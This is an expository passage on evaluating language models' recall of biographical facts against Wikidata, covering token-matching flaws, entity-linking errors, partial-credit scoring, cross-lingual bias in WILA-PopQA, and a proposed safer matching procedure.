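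The scores for publication dates depended heavily on the threshold. The matching rule for dates was slightly different, dividing by the number of distinct tokens in the two values combined. On the same 50 answers, F1 was 0.10 under the strictest setting, 0.30 at 0.6 and 0.96 at 0.4, where any two dates in the same year matched. Even the 0.96 isn't evidence that the model remembered the dates, because Boudourides had included each paper's year in the request.

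### Places, countries and fields of work

Changing the threshold hardly affects the other fields. Their F1 scores vary by at most 0.005, and birthplace stays between 0.135 and 0.136. Boudourides can fairly conclude that 0.6 was not an unlucky choice, but the stability doesn't show that the rule works for places. "Breslau" and "Wrocław" are the German and Polish names of the same city, but they share no token, so they don't match at any threshold. "Rocken" and "Röcken" never match either, because the program doesn't remove accents.

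The low birthplace score could therefore have several causes. The model may have named the wrong town, described someone else with the same name, or given the right town under another name. Because the prompt asked for a "city or region", it may also have answered with a province or the nearest large city where Wikidata lists a village. Wikidata itself may have the wrong birthplace or none. Missing birthplaces explain only a minority of the misses, and the published totals do not distinguish between the other causes. Reading a couple of hundred pairs in the item-level comparison would show whether the model was mostly wrong or answering at a different level of detail. A matching rule that graded places in tiers could record this difference automatically.

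Containment causes its own problems because it compares letters rather than words. "Russia" matches "Russian Empire" and "Austria" matches "Austrian Empire" because the longer name contains the shorter one. "Germany" fails to match "German Empire", which neither contains it nor shares a token with it. All three answers name a modern country in place of the state that existed at the time, so only English spelling determines which ones match. Similarly, "logic" would match "theological ethics" because "theological" contains it.

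In a sample of philosophers, the answer "philosophy" is especially likely to be counted as correct, because it matches "philosophy of law", "natural philosophy" and "history of philosophy". The program also lets several answers match the same reference value. If a record contains only "philosophy" and the model lists moral philosophy, political philosophy and philosophy of religion, it gets three true positives from one recorded field. The estimate of about 1,095 recorded fields of work, which comes from adding matches to omissions, may therefore be too high. Precision for field of work, already low at 0.185, would probably be lower if each reference value could be used only once.

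### Seventy-six facts and the wrong Hamlet

A comparison can also fail before it reaches any values if the program looks up the wrong item. Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026) give a clear example in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They had language models generate facts for expert systems, which are programs that draw conclusions from explicit facts and rules. To check some of these facts automatically, they extracted 76 facts from GPT-4.1's output on William Shakespeare, Jane Austen, Karl Marx and the Second World War. The facts covered authorship, publication, location, influence, and years of birth and death.

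Their program used Wikidata's search function to match each name to an item, then checked whether that item had the stated relation.

| Outcome | Facts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| verified | 36 | 47.4% |
| entity-mapping failure | 26 | 34.2% |
| not found in Wikidata | 13 | 17.1% |
| kind of relation not supported | 1 | 1.3% |

GPT-4.1 initially scored below 50% on facts about some of the best-documented subjects in history. Garrido-Merchán and Puente then inspected the 26 mapping failures, which the program had treated as contradictions, and found that in 24 of them it had checked a correct fact against the wrong Wikidata item. Adding these 24 to the 36 verified facts gave a corrected accuracy of 60 out of 62, or 96.8%.

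The published accuracy is based on only 62 of the 76 facts, 60 of which were correct. It leaves out 13 facts that the program didn't find in Wikidata and one it couldn't test. Accuracy across all 76 would be between 79%, if all 14 of these were false, and 97%, if all were true. The published figure is therefore close to the top of the possible range.

Influences probably make up many of the missing facts. The program verified none of the nine it tried, which Garrido-Merchán and Puente attribute to gaps in Wikidata. They may well be right, but in that case the 96.8% is very weak evidence of how well GPT-4.1 recalls influences. Readers can't trace the 14 facts exactly, because the breakdown by relation adds up to 67 facts with 39 verified, instead of 76 with 36.

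Garrido-Merchán and Puente describe inspecting the failures by hand but not the 36 successes, and correcting failures alone can only raise the score. False matches are less likely in their test than under the token rule, because the program looked for a specific relation between two items, but nobody can rule them out without reading some of the matches.

Of the 21 years of birth and death, 20 were verified. This is a much easier test than the one on the philosophers, since the subjects were extremely famous and only the year had to be right. Only 9 of the 18 facts about authorship were verified, mainly because titles are ambiguous. For example, Garrido-Merchán and Puente report that the search for *Hamlet* returned the 1948 film (Q5084) instead of Shakespeare's play (Q41567), so the check on the play's author failed.

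The example contains another mix-up. Q5084 is Wikidata's item for a hamlet, which the online place list *hamlet* describes as a small settlement in a rural area. The film's number is Q27178, according to *Hamlet (1948)*, an entry in the Cinema Belgica film database. Either the program searched for the author of a type of settlement, or the paper gives the wrong number. A search limited to written works would have excluded both the settlement and the film.

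### Namesakes, aliases and transliteration

The token rule handles historical names badly because several people can share a name and one person can have several. "Fichte" matches both Johann Gottlieb Fichte and his son Immanuel Hermann, who was also a philosopher. "J. G. Fichte" clearly means the father, but it fails because it shares only one token in three with his full name. Max Stirner scores zero against his real name, Johann Kaspar Schmidt, as does Alexander Herzen against Aleksandr Gertsen, the strict transliteration of his name from Russian.

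In *When Names Cross Scripts*, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested how accurately different methods could tell whether two names referred to the same person, using only the names. The names were of people from the Mongol world, as recorded by sources in different languages and scripts. The main test had 316 pairs, half of them referring to the same person, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Exact matching was right 48.4% of the time. Converting the names to plain Latin letters and allowing for small spelling differences raised this to 59.8%, and a multilingual embedding model, which compares text by meaning, reached 64.9%.

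The published scores imply that exact matching recognised none of the 158 same-person pairs and wrongly merged five pairs of different people with identical names. An accuracy of 48.4% means 153 correct pairs, and a macro-F1 of 0.326 is possible only if all 153 were pairs of different people. The collection includes two historical figures named Oghul Qaimish, who had different dates, relatives and political settings.

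Chen and Zhang gave five such pairs to five language models. From the names alone, the models gave no correct answers in 25 attempts. With short descriptions from historical sources, including details such as dates, family and office, they got 24 right and declined to answer once. This shows that the models needed biographical information that the spelling of the names didn't provide. The whole test with descriptions had only 108 pairs, all chosen because good sources existed for both names, so it doesn't show that models can answer correctly about poorly documented people.

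A familiar name can lead a model to a wrong match even when it has good evidence against it. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, judged 94.4% of the pairs correctly from the descriptions alone, but 88.0% when it also saw the names. All 13 of its errors with the names shown were false mergers, and it had kept ten of those pairs apart when the names were hidden. The overall difference is too small to rule out chance, but a tester who uses a small model to link names should expect false mergers.

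If the tester uses the date of birth a model gives to decide which Kuno Fischer it has described, that date cannot also test the model's recall, because a wrong date would point to another person or to nobody. The identifying details have to come from outside the model's answer. The simplest way is to put one in the question and leave it out of the scoring.

Models used as judges also have difficulty with scripts. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked models whether two names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, belonged to the same person. With prompts in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 35.1% of the true pairs when the names were in Latin letters and 8.5% when they were in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Marathi. It rejected almost all the false pairs in both scripts. Gemma-2-2b tended to accept too many pairs instead. In Devanagari, it accepted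 91.8% of the true pairs but rejected only 25.2% of the false ones.

These are small models, and newer ones would probably do better, but the finding about the threshold is more general. When Gopal and colleagues added a single constant to Qwen's score for "yes", its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and false pairs) rose from 0.525 to 0.879. Its scores contained much of the information needed to tell true pairs from false ones, but its threshold for "yes" was misplaced. Automatic conversion to Latin letters didn't reliably help, and it reproduced the usual Latin spelling for fewer than 5% of names. Recorded aliases are therefore a better basis for matching than a transliteration program, although Wikidata lists aliases separately for each language and doesn't link equivalent entries across languages.

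Adding aliases fixes only some missed matches. *FactNet* (2026) is a project that connects Wikidata statements to sentences in Wikipedia. Its annotators reviewed 500 cases in which a program had found no matching sentence. Where the page did express the statement, missing aliases caused 19% of the failures and wording that the strict matcher couldn't recognise caused 46%. Most of the rest occurred because the text was outside the sections the program had searched.

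### Errors in the answer key

Even when a program compares several candidates before choosing a Wikidata item, the answer key may contain a different item number for the same thing. *It's All About the Confidence* (Santini, van Erp and Alam, 2026) describes a system that links names in nineteenth- and twentieth-century texts to Wikidata. One model retrieves 20 to 50 candidate items for a name. A larger language model then receives each candidate's label, description, type and earliest recorded date, and either picks one or rejects them all. The best versions reached F1 scores between 0.50 and 0.72, depending on the collection and language.

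The researchers sampled 100 of the system's errors and compared each prediction with the answer key.

| Relation between prediction and answer key | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| no relation | 59 | Électre linked to an unrelated item |
| same thing | 18 | two items for Sophocles |
| nearly the same | 5 | two newspapers called *L'Époque*, from different periods |
| related | 13 | Oedipus instead of the play *Oedipus at Colonus* |
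| broader or narrower | 5 | a single book of the *Iliad* instead of the whole poem |

Of the 100 errors, 18 were not actually errors. Most of these were names that annotators had marked as having no Wikidata item, but in many cases one had since been added and the system found it. Others came from duplicate items. For Sophocles, the answer key had Q11950683 and the system chose Q7235, which is the same man. Apollo also has two items, one as Apollo and one as Phoebus, though Santini and colleagues classed that pair as nearly the same.

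The 18% is a share of the errors, not of all answers, so the system would still be far from perfect with a corrected key. Old newspapers are also harder to process than a list of names from a language model, because scanning errors garble the text. But outdated keys and duplicate items can affect any test against Wikidata. In the music periodicals, which mention many little-known composers and performers, the retrieval model's confidence predicted less reliably whether it had found the right item. So the names of the philosophers a language model is least likely to remember may also be the hardest to link.

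### A safer matching procedure

More programming and some manual review can prevent most of these faults. A test on historical figures could work as follows.

1. Save a dated copy of the records, and identify each person by item number. Give the model one detail besides the name, such as the title of a book, and don't score that detail. If the name and the detail still fit two people, exclude them or separate them by hand.

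2. Remove differences in spelling that carry no information. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), a study of how models handle facts that have changed, has a good recipe: standardise the characters, ignore case, accents and punctuation, and then look for whole words from the item's English label and aliases. Requiring whole words stops "Russia" from matching "Russian". For historical names, add the aliases in other languages. The study's rule accepts a reply with several names if any one of them is right, so limit the number of answers in advance.

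3. Link each name to an item of the right type and period, then compare item numbers instead of words. Follow redirects from merged items and treat known duplicates as one. When several candidates remain, leave the decision to a person.

4. Compare years with years, months with months and days with days, and go no further than the precision of the record. Wikidata's help page on dates has a query that retrieves the precision code along with the date. Fischer's date then has the right year and the wrong month and day. An answer of 12 May 1824 agrees with a record that has only 1824, and 1 January 1831 does not. Before marking a day wrong, look for a date of baptism (P1636), which for many people is the only exact date known.

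5. For places, note whether the two are the same, whether one lies inside the other, or whether they are separate. A language model can do some of this if someone checks its work: the judge in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* agreed with the final labels on 92.7% of 96 answers.

6. In lists, let each reference value match only one answer.

7. Report answers that could not be checked separately from answers that were wrong, and keep both in the total. The 76 facts from GPT-4.1 would then come out as 60 correct, 2 wrong and 14 unchecked.

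8. Read a random sample of the matches as well as the misses. Then compare each answer with somebody else's record and count how many still match. Boudourides did something similar for the thesaurus, where the average overlap fell from 0.081 to 0.0005 when he compared the model's entries with the wrong headings. He did not report such a check for the philosophers. At a threshold of 0.5, it would have matched every 1 January with every other 1 January, whatever the year.

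## Deceased people asked about in nine languages

In *A Wikidata-Based Framework to Measure Cross-Lingual Bias in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Iferroudjene, Poggel and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for the date of birth, birthplace, country of citizenship and occupation of 2,079 dead people. They asked every question in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Polish and Russian. They graded the answers in tiers, so that a wrong town in the right country scored higher than a wrong country. The models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, and are small by current standards, with 7 to 16 billion parameters.

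WILA-PopQA was mainly designed to test whether the language of a question changes the answer, and whether it helps to ask about a Polish writer in Polish. The models almost never got dates of birth right but appeared to do fairly well on birthplaces. Part of this gap is real, and the rest comes from how the answers were scored.

### Matching people on fame

Iferroudjene and colleagues started from a copy of Wikidata dated 28 October 2023. They assigned people to languages by property P1412 (languages spoken, written or signed) and kept writers, politicians, actors and members of the broad class "creator". To avoid handling data about living people, they required a date and place of death. Each person also needed at least nine Wikipedia sitelinks and, for every selected property, at least one value with a label in all nine languages.

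The label requirement probably made the birthplace question easier. It excluded people born in villages with no Hindi or Arabic label, for example, so those who remained tended to come from internationally known places. The requirement cut the English-speaking group from 14,376 people to 6,075 and the Chinese-speaking group from 632 to 267.

The researchers then sorted each group into bands of five sitelinks. In each band, they counted the people in the language with the fewest and drew that many at random from each language. The band from 10 to 14 sitelinks supplied 96 people per language, for example, and the band from 65 to 69 supplied one. This gave 231 people per language, with almost the same spread of fame across languages. More than half of them have fewer than 15 sitelinks, so most are neither very famous nor truly obscure.

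If the English speakers had 30 sitelinks on average and the Hindi speakers 12, a model might score higher on the English speakers because it is more accurate about the English-speaking world or because it is more accurate about famous people. Equal bands rule out the second explanation, at least as far as sitelinks measure fame. Differences in fame also can't explain differences in score between question languages, because the Arabic and English questions, for example, are about the same 2,079 people.

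The language groups are approximate. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) found that Wikidata lists English as a language for 29.8% of its people and Hindi for only 0.17%, which shows how unevenly editors fill in P1412. The property also covers non-native languages. "Sinologist" is among the ten most common occupations that Iferroudjene and colleagues list for Chinese speakers, so that group may well include Europeans who studied China.

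Another weakness is that the researchers used a person's English label when Wikidata had none in the language of the question. Only 18.2% of all people in Wikidata have a Hindi label. The share must be much higher among people with nine or more sitelinks, but some of the Hindi questions probably contained a name in Latin letters.

### How much a near miss earns

Each model answered each question once, with one person and one property per prompt. Boudourides had put 20 philosophers in a request but allowed blank answers. The prompts here required an answer and included no instructions for what to do if the model didn't know.

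| Credit | Date of birth | Citizenship | Birthplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | day, month and year right | same name | same name or same Wikidata item |
| 0.9 | | recorded alias | |
| 0.85 | | one name contains the other | |
| 0.8 | | demonym, such as "Prussian" | wrong city, right country |
| 0.75 | | predecessor or successor state | |
| 0.7 | year and month right | | same city under a historical name |
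| 0.65 | | | other match accepted by the judge |
| 0.5 | only the year right | | |

The simple rule for dates never accepts a wrong year, unlike token overlap. For countries and places, the program first converts an answer from any language into English through Wikidata's programming interface, with the large model DeepSeek-V3 as a fallback. It then tries the tiers from the top down. If every automatic comparison fails, DeepSeek-V3 judges whether the answer should count.

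The birthplace scale needs fixing because a wrong city can score higher than the right one under an older name. If the correct answer is St Petersburg, Leningrad earns 0.7 as a historical match, which is the researchers' own example, while Moscow would earn 0.8 for being in the same country. In practice, the program should usually find that Leningrad and St Petersburg share an item number and give full credit before it reaches the historical-match tier.

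For occupations, Iferroudjene and colleagues used BLEURT, a trained model that rates how similar two texts are in meaning. They compared every occupation in the answer with every occupation in the record and kept only the highest rating. A model can therefore list ten occupations, nine of them wrong, without lowering its score.

### Ferdinand Lassalle, citizen of Prussia

Ferdinand Lassalle (Q75784), a founder of the German labour movement, is an example of how these rules apply to someone whose country no longer exists. According to EntityFacts' *Ferdinand Lassalle*, his Wikidata record lists his date of birth as 11 April 1825, his birthplace as Wrocław and his country as the Kingdom of Prussia. EBSCO's *Ferdinand Lassalle*, a short biography, gives his birthplace as "Breslau, Prussia (now Wrocław, Poland)", which is likely to be closer to the wording in a model's training data. The answers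 below are invented, and the scores are what the published rules should give.

| Question | Answer | Credit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| date of birth | 1825-04-11 | 1.0 | exact |
| date of birth | 1825-04-23 | 0.7 | wrong day |
| date of birth | 1825-09-11 | 0.5 | wrong month |
| date of birth | 1824-04-11 | 0 | wrong year |
| citizenship | Kingdom of Prussia | 1.0 | exact |
| citizenship | Prussia | 0.9 or 0.85 | alias, or part of the full name |
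| citizenship | Germany | 0.75 | later state, if the program finds the link |
| birthplace | Breslau | 1.0 | same item as Wrocław |
| birthplace | Warsaw | 0.8 | same country as Wrocław today |
| birthplace | Berlin | 0, unless the judge accepts it | different country today |

Most people would answer "Germany", although Lassalle died in 1864, seven years before the German Empire was founded. Whether that answer scores 0.75 depends on how many links between states the program follows. WikiDP's *Kingdom of Prussia (Q27306)*, which displays the kingdom's Wikidata statements, lists one successor (P1366), the Free State of Prussia, and lists the German Empire as the country (P17). Neither is the present Federal Republic, so a program that follows only one link doesn't reach it and has to leave the question to the judge.

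Even so, this clearly improves on Boudourides's rule, which treats "Germany" and "Kingdom of Prussia" as a complete mismatch instead of deducting a quarter of a point. The penalty is still arbitrary, because editors are inconsistent about states that no longer exist. The tailor and communist Friedrich Leßner was also born in 1825, but Inventaire's *Friedrich Leßner*, which draws on Wikidata, lists Germany as his country of citizenship. The answer "Germany" would therefore earn 1.0 for Leßner but at most 0.75 for Lassalle.

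The birthplace rule compares present-day countries, so for Lassalle, who was born in Breslau in 1825, the program gives credit for Warsaw but not Berlin. At the time, Berlin was the capital of the state that included Breslau, and Warsaw was under Russian rule. HistoGIS, a database of historical borders, has an outline of Prussia for 1815 to 1834 with the number Q27306. With such outlines, a program could take dates into account and check that Breslau and Berlin were in the same state when Lassalle was born.

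### The judge and the snapshot

To check the judge, the researchers drew 198 of its decisions, half about citizenship and half about birthplaces, and had two people assess each one. The main annotators, who worked in the language of the question, agreed with 91.4% of the decisions overall, 94.9% for birthplaces and 87.9% for citizenship. Most of the disagreements involved cases where one state had replaced another, so the judge is least reliable on cases like Lassalle's. The annotators rejected 9 of the 90 answers the judge had accepted and accepted 8 of the 108 it had rejected.

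That is respectable for a fallback. But the check covers only answers that reached the judge, not the conversion into English, the aliases, the substring rule or the query that gives Warsaw its 0.8.

The age of the 2023 Wikidata snapshot matters less for dead people than for the living, but editors still correct dates, add citizenships and merge items. A newer model may give a corrected date and be marked wrong because the snapshot has the old one. The program also looks up aliases, successor states and countries on the live Wikidata, so the same answers could score differently next year.

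A bigger worry is that Iferroudjene and colleagues used Wikidata's "truthy" export, which has no precision codes and turns a bare year into 1 January. If the record has only 1825 and a model gives the true full date, the model usually scores 0.5 instead of 1.0. The export also converts Julian dates to Gregorian, so a model that gives a nineteenth-century Russian writer's birthday in the old calendar loses 0.3, or 0.5 if the 12-day difference puts the date in another month. Some answers in the "only the year right" tier may therefore be completely correct.

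### Scores for twelve models

| Model | Date of birth | Birthplace | Citizenship | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.093 | 0.681 | 0.879 | 0.389 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.088 | 0.689 | 0.866 | 0.294 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.046 | 0.644 | 0.858 | 0.344 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.034 | 0.701 | 0.850 | 0.320 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.050 | 0.663 | 0.846 | 0.332 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.046 | 0.610 | 0.821 | 0.313 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.014 | 0.642 | 0.819 | 0.277 |
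| GLM-4-9B | 0.009 | 0.589 | 0.786 | 0.284 |
| Nemotron-9B | 0.009 | 0.503 | 0.783 | 0.224 |
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 0.027 | 0.520 | 0.743 | 0.263 |
| Moonlight-16B | 0.003 | 0.447 | 0.701 | 0.241 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.000 | 0.447 | 0.688 | 0.193 |

The first three columns are F1 scores, weighted by tier and averaged over the nine question languages. The last is a BLEURT rating, which has a different scale, so comparing it with the F1 scores doesn't show that the models know birthplaces better than occupations.

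Every model recalls citizenship most accurately, then birthplace, with date of birth far behind. Larger models do not reliably rank higher. The two 16-billion-parameter models rank near the bottom, but both are mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network at a time (2.4 and 3 billion parameters in these models).

### How far off the dates were

The appendix to the study has a count of date answers, which Boudourides's totals couldn't provide. Put together, its figures look like this:

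| Answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| exact date | 2,641 | 1.0% |
| right year and month | 3,358 | 1.2% |
| right year only | 19,918 | 7.2% |
| 1 to 10 years off | 43,655 | 15.8% |
| 11 to 50 years off | 88,953 | 32.2% |
| more than 50 years off | 86,014 | 31.1% |
| other replies, mostly wordy or in the wrong format | 31,941 | 11.6% |

The shares are based on 276,480 answers, but asking 12 models about 2,079 people in nine languages gives only 224,532. The higher count would require 2,560 people. Iferroudjene and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the higher count may come from an earlier, larger version of the sample.

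The discrepancy doesn't explain the models' low accuracy. Even if none of the surplus answers had the right year, excluding them would raise the share with the right year only from 9.4% to 11.5%, and the share of exact dates from 1.0% to 1.2%.

These figures are very low for people with articles in at least nine languages. Based on Boudourides's strictest setting, gpt-4.1-mini gave the right date for an estimated 13% of his philosophers, many of whom are far less known. Differences between the models probably explain most of the gap, but the unexplained denominator is a reason to recheck the pipeline before relying on the exact percentages.

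The models wrote 88.1% of their answers as a year, month and day, as the prompt asked, so they did not fail because they misunderstood the format. About nine in ten of these correctly formatted answers had the wrong year. In 5,409 cases, a model only copied the letters of the format.

Among well-formed dates with the wrong year, the median error was 37 years and the mean 63.6, and four in five were more than a decade out. These figures give only modest support to Iferroudjene and colleagues' suggestion that a language model works as a "close-enough" retriever, which finds the approximate period but not the precise number. Such answers would be little help in telling whether someone belonged to the generation of 1848 or that of 1890. The average hides large differences between models, however, and Phi-4 may fit the "close-enough" description much better than OLMo-3-7B.

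### Does partial credit explain the gap?

Across the 12 models, the average score is about 0.59 for birthplaces and 0.03 for dates of birth. Partial credit is much more generous for places than for dates. A model that always named a wrong city in the right country would average 0.8, above the best model's 0.701. A model that got the country right for 80% of people, roughly the average citizenship score, but never the city, would average 0.64. Models could therefore get the published birthplace scores with almost no knowledge of birthplaces.

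That extreme is unlikely, because the models were surely right about many people from capitals and other large cities, and the label requirement favoured such people. But Iferroudjene and colleagues don't publish the number of answers in each birthplace tier, so readers can't tell whether the models named the right city for 10% of people or 50%.

More generous scoring of dates makes much less difference. Under the existing scoring, the plain average over all date answers is 0.054, which is higher than the average F1 because the two measures combine the answers differently. Giving full credit for every correct year raises the plain average only to 0.094. It reaches 0.57, close to the average for birthplaces, only if any year within 50 years of the truth gets full credit, and a program that answered "1880" for everyone might score quite well under that rule.

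The models do fail on dates, but the size of the gap between dates and places is unknown. The most informative test would compare the share of answers that give the right year to the share that give the right city. The researchers' released evaluation files may be enough to do this. Even this comparison would somewhat favour places, because a model guessing from a person's name and nationality will name the right city, such as Paris or Moscow, more often than the right year.

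### The language of the question

Arabic questions produced the lowest scores for all three properties scored by F1. English and German questions produced the best results for citizenship and dates, and Italian questions did so for birthplaces. The weaker models' scores also varied more across question languages. The standard deviation of birthplace scores across the nine languages was 0.198 for Moonlight-16B and 0.062 for Qwen3-14B.

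According to the study's abstract, the language of the question is the dominant source of variation. To test this, the researchers averaged the scores of all models for each of the 81 pairs of question language and person's language, then broke down the variation between those averages.

| Property | Person's language | Question's language | Neither alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| date of birth | 45.3% | 27.5% | 27.2% |
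| birthplace | 26.8% | 62.7% | 10.5% |
| citizenship | 50.6% | 41.5% | 7.9% |
| occupation | 5.5% | 91.1% | 3.5% |

The question's language matters more than the person's language only for birthplaces and occupations. For dates, the person's language matters more, and for citizenship the two matter about equally, with the person's slightly ahead. Birthplaces and occupations, the two properties that support the headline finding, each have a measurement problem.

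Italian scored highest on birthplaces for every model and every group of people, but the wording of its prompt could account for some or all of that lead. The prompts in the other languages asked for the name of a city or locality. The Italian one told the model to reply only with the *paese* where the person was born, and *paese* can mean either a small town or a country. A model that took it to mean "country" could answer "Germania" and perhaps score 0.8 for the right country without risking a wrong city. Reading a few dozen Italian answers would settle whether this happened.

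BLEURT may score occupation answers higher in some languages than in others, even when the answers are equally good, as with one in English and one in Arabic. The study's design provides no way to separate this effect from a difference in recall.

Asking in the person's own language didn't reliably help. Italian questions worked best for birthplaces whether or not the person spoke Italian, and the models did substantially better on Arabic speakers when asked in English or German than in Arabic. Chinese questions did stand out for the birth dates of Chinese speakers. Iferroudjene and colleagues think the likely cause is the training data of the two Qwen3 models, which come from the Chinese company Alibaba.

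The choice of people probably explains much of this result. Someone with articles in nine or more languages usually has an English one, so a model can learn the person's birthplace in English whatever language they spoke. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tested the opposite case, using questions about articles that existed in only one of 12 Wikipedias, such as the German page on Tobias Meister, who dubs Brad Pitt. When open models about the size of those in WILA-PopQA answered correctly in the article's language, they also answered correctly in another language only 17% to 40% of the time. For the best closed models of early 2025, the figure was about two thirds. Models were more likely to answer correctly in both languages when the two shared a script.

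A training experiment also supports this. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on English and continued its training on Persian text, after deleting every Persian sentence that mentioned the people and things in their test. They then tested the model in Persian, with five similar answer choices for each question. For an Iranian's birthplace, the wrong choices were other large Iranian cities. Most facts that the model got right in English didn't carry over, and facts about Persian subjects, which are rare in English text, hardly carried over at all. The model is tiny, with 572 million parameters, but the researchers knew exactly what text it was trained on, whereas the exact training data of the models in WILA-PopQA is unknown.

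Models can also name a person more often when asked in the local language. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked 11 models in 12 languages who had made 21 disputed inventions and discoveries. The models named Alexander Popov as an inventor of radio in 85% of answers to Russian questions and about half of the answers in other languages. They named his rival Guglielmo Marconi in nearly all answers, regardless of language. However, the models had to come up with a person rather than recall a fact about someone already named.

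Models do not always recall local facts best in the local language. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) put 100 questions about official statistics to eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. They asked the questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in English and four Nigerian languages. On average, the models answered about half of the British and American questions correctly in English, but only 20% of the Nigerian ones. They did worst on Nigerian questions in Yorùbá, at 11.2%. Letting them reply in English barely helped, so they mostly didn't have the facts in any language. Population figures are very different from birthplaces, but the result suggests why models might do badly on Arabic questions about Arabic speakers: both the language and the facts are scarce in the training data.

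A model may score low in one language even when it remembers the answer. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in another language, with the answer only in the second. Llama-3.1-8B, which is also in WILA-PopQA, answered correctly 15.9 percentage points more often when the question was in the language of the article that contained the answer. The difference was 12.1 points for Qwen3-8B and very small for the closed models. Since the language of the question affected these two small models even when the answer was in the text they were given, some of the variation in WILA-PopQA probably comes from how models handle the question rather than what they remember.

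Iferroudjene and colleagues requested dates in the same numerical format in all nine languages, which avoided one possible source of error. In *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) took 300 Japanese people per era from Wikidata and asked models for their birth years in both the Gregorian calendar and the Japanese one, which counts years from the start of each imperial era. All the models, including those trained mainly for Japanese, did better with Gregorian years. When some of the Japanese models gave the correct era year for a person, they got that person's Gregorian year wrong about half the time.

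## Giving credit for a correct year or country

In WILA-PopQA, a full date earned half credit if only its year was right. That is generous, because someone who reads "23 September 1825" can't tell that only the year is reliable. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, published in November 2026, Lukas Ellinger and Georg Groh scored answers by how much they assert. A model that answers "1825" gets credit for a correct year, while one that adds a wrong day and month loses a point. They also tested whether models can learn to give only as much detail as they can get right.

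Ellinger and Groh chose their subjects from Wikipedia's "vital articles", biographies that its editors consider central to an encyclopedia. They kept 1,640 of the 1,929 people on the list and took their dates and places of birth and death from Wikidata. All but one have a recorded date of birth, but only 1,264 have a usable birthplace, because every place had to include a city. These people are far better known than most of Boudourides's philosophers. A tenth of them formed the test set. Judging by the published percentages, it had 318 questions about dates and 254 about places.

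### From day to century, from city to continent

A rule-based program reads the date in each answer and works out how precise it is. A full date contains all its coarser versions, so 14 March 1879 also gives March 1879, 1879, the 1870s and the nineteenth century. For places, a small language model picks out the names, and a second program finds their Wikidata items and fills in the region, country and continent. An answer that contradicts itself counts as an error. In one example, a model puts a woman's birth in North Rhine-Westphalia and then "more precisely" in Munich, which is in Bavaria. It gets no credit for the country, although both places are in Germany.

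An answer counts as correct if it matches the record at the answer's level of detail, so "1879" is correct for someone born on 14 March 1879. An answer more detailed than the record counts as an error even if it is true, because the record can't confirm the extra detail.

This rule is reasonable for ancient figures, since a model that gives a full date for one has probably made it up. For better-documented people, it can penalise real knowledge, much as Boudourides's matching rule does.

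### What a correct year is worth

Ellinger and Groh base the credit for a correct answer on how far it narrows down the possibilities:

credit = log(possibilities before the answer / possibilities after it) / log(possibilities before the answer / possibilities after the finest answer)

For dates, the starting point is a span of 1,000 years, or 365,000 days, and the most precise answer is a single day. A correct year receives log(1,000) / log(365,000), or 0.539, and a correct century receives log(10) / log(365,000), or 0.180. For places, the starting point is the 1,092 cities in the dataset, and the credit for a country depends on how many of those cities a typical country contains.

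| Date | Years left open | Credit | Place | Cities left open | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| day | 1/365 | 1.000 | city | 1 | 1.000 |
| month | 1/12 | 0.733 | region | 4.18 | 0.796 |
| year | 1 | 0.539 | country | 32 | 0.505 |
| decade | 10 | 0.360 | continent | 307 | 0.181 |
| century | 100 | 0.180 | | | |

An abstention scores 0 and any error scores −1, however large or small. A birth year off by one year scores the same as one off by five centuries.

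Suppose a model is certain of the year and has a probability p of getting the day right. If it gives the full date, its expected score is p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1), or 2p − 1. If it gives only the year, it scores 0.539. The full date therefore has the higher expected score only when p is above 77%. When the model is certain of the country but not the city, the threshold for naming the city is 75%.

The penalty also determines when a model should abstain. Giving a full date scores better on average than abstaining if the date has more than a 50% chance of being right, but the threshold is 65% for a year and 85% for a century. The threshold is higher for vaguer answers because they earn less credit when right and lose just as much when wrong.

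These thresholds depend on the scale. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, introduced this kind of scoring and reduced credit by a fixed factor at each coarser level. They scored both errors and abstentions 0, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, instead based credit on counts of people in Wikidata. About 20,000 of the 12.4 million people in Wikidata were born in London and 135,000 in England, so "born in London" earns 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. Even a correct city earns well below full credit on this scale because it still fits thousands of people.

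Scales of this kind cannot distinguish knowledge from a guess based on the person's name. Yona, Aharoni and Geva note that less specific answers are easier to guess, so a correct country is weaker evidence of recall than its credit of 0.505 suggests.

### Wrong dates with the right year

Ellinger and Groh tested four open models, all small by current standards. They first scored the models' original answers. Then they reduced the answers to one fixed level of detail, such as the year, leaving any that were already coarser unchanged. For each model, they chose the level that gave the best score on the test questions, so these scores benefit from hindsight.

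| Model | Parameters | Dates right | Dates right after cutting back | Places right | Places right after cutting back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 | 1.2 billion | 13.8% | 87.1% (century) | 31.1% | 58.7% (country) |
| Ministral 3 | 3 billion | 38.4% | 74.5% (year) | 44.1% | 63.8% (country) |
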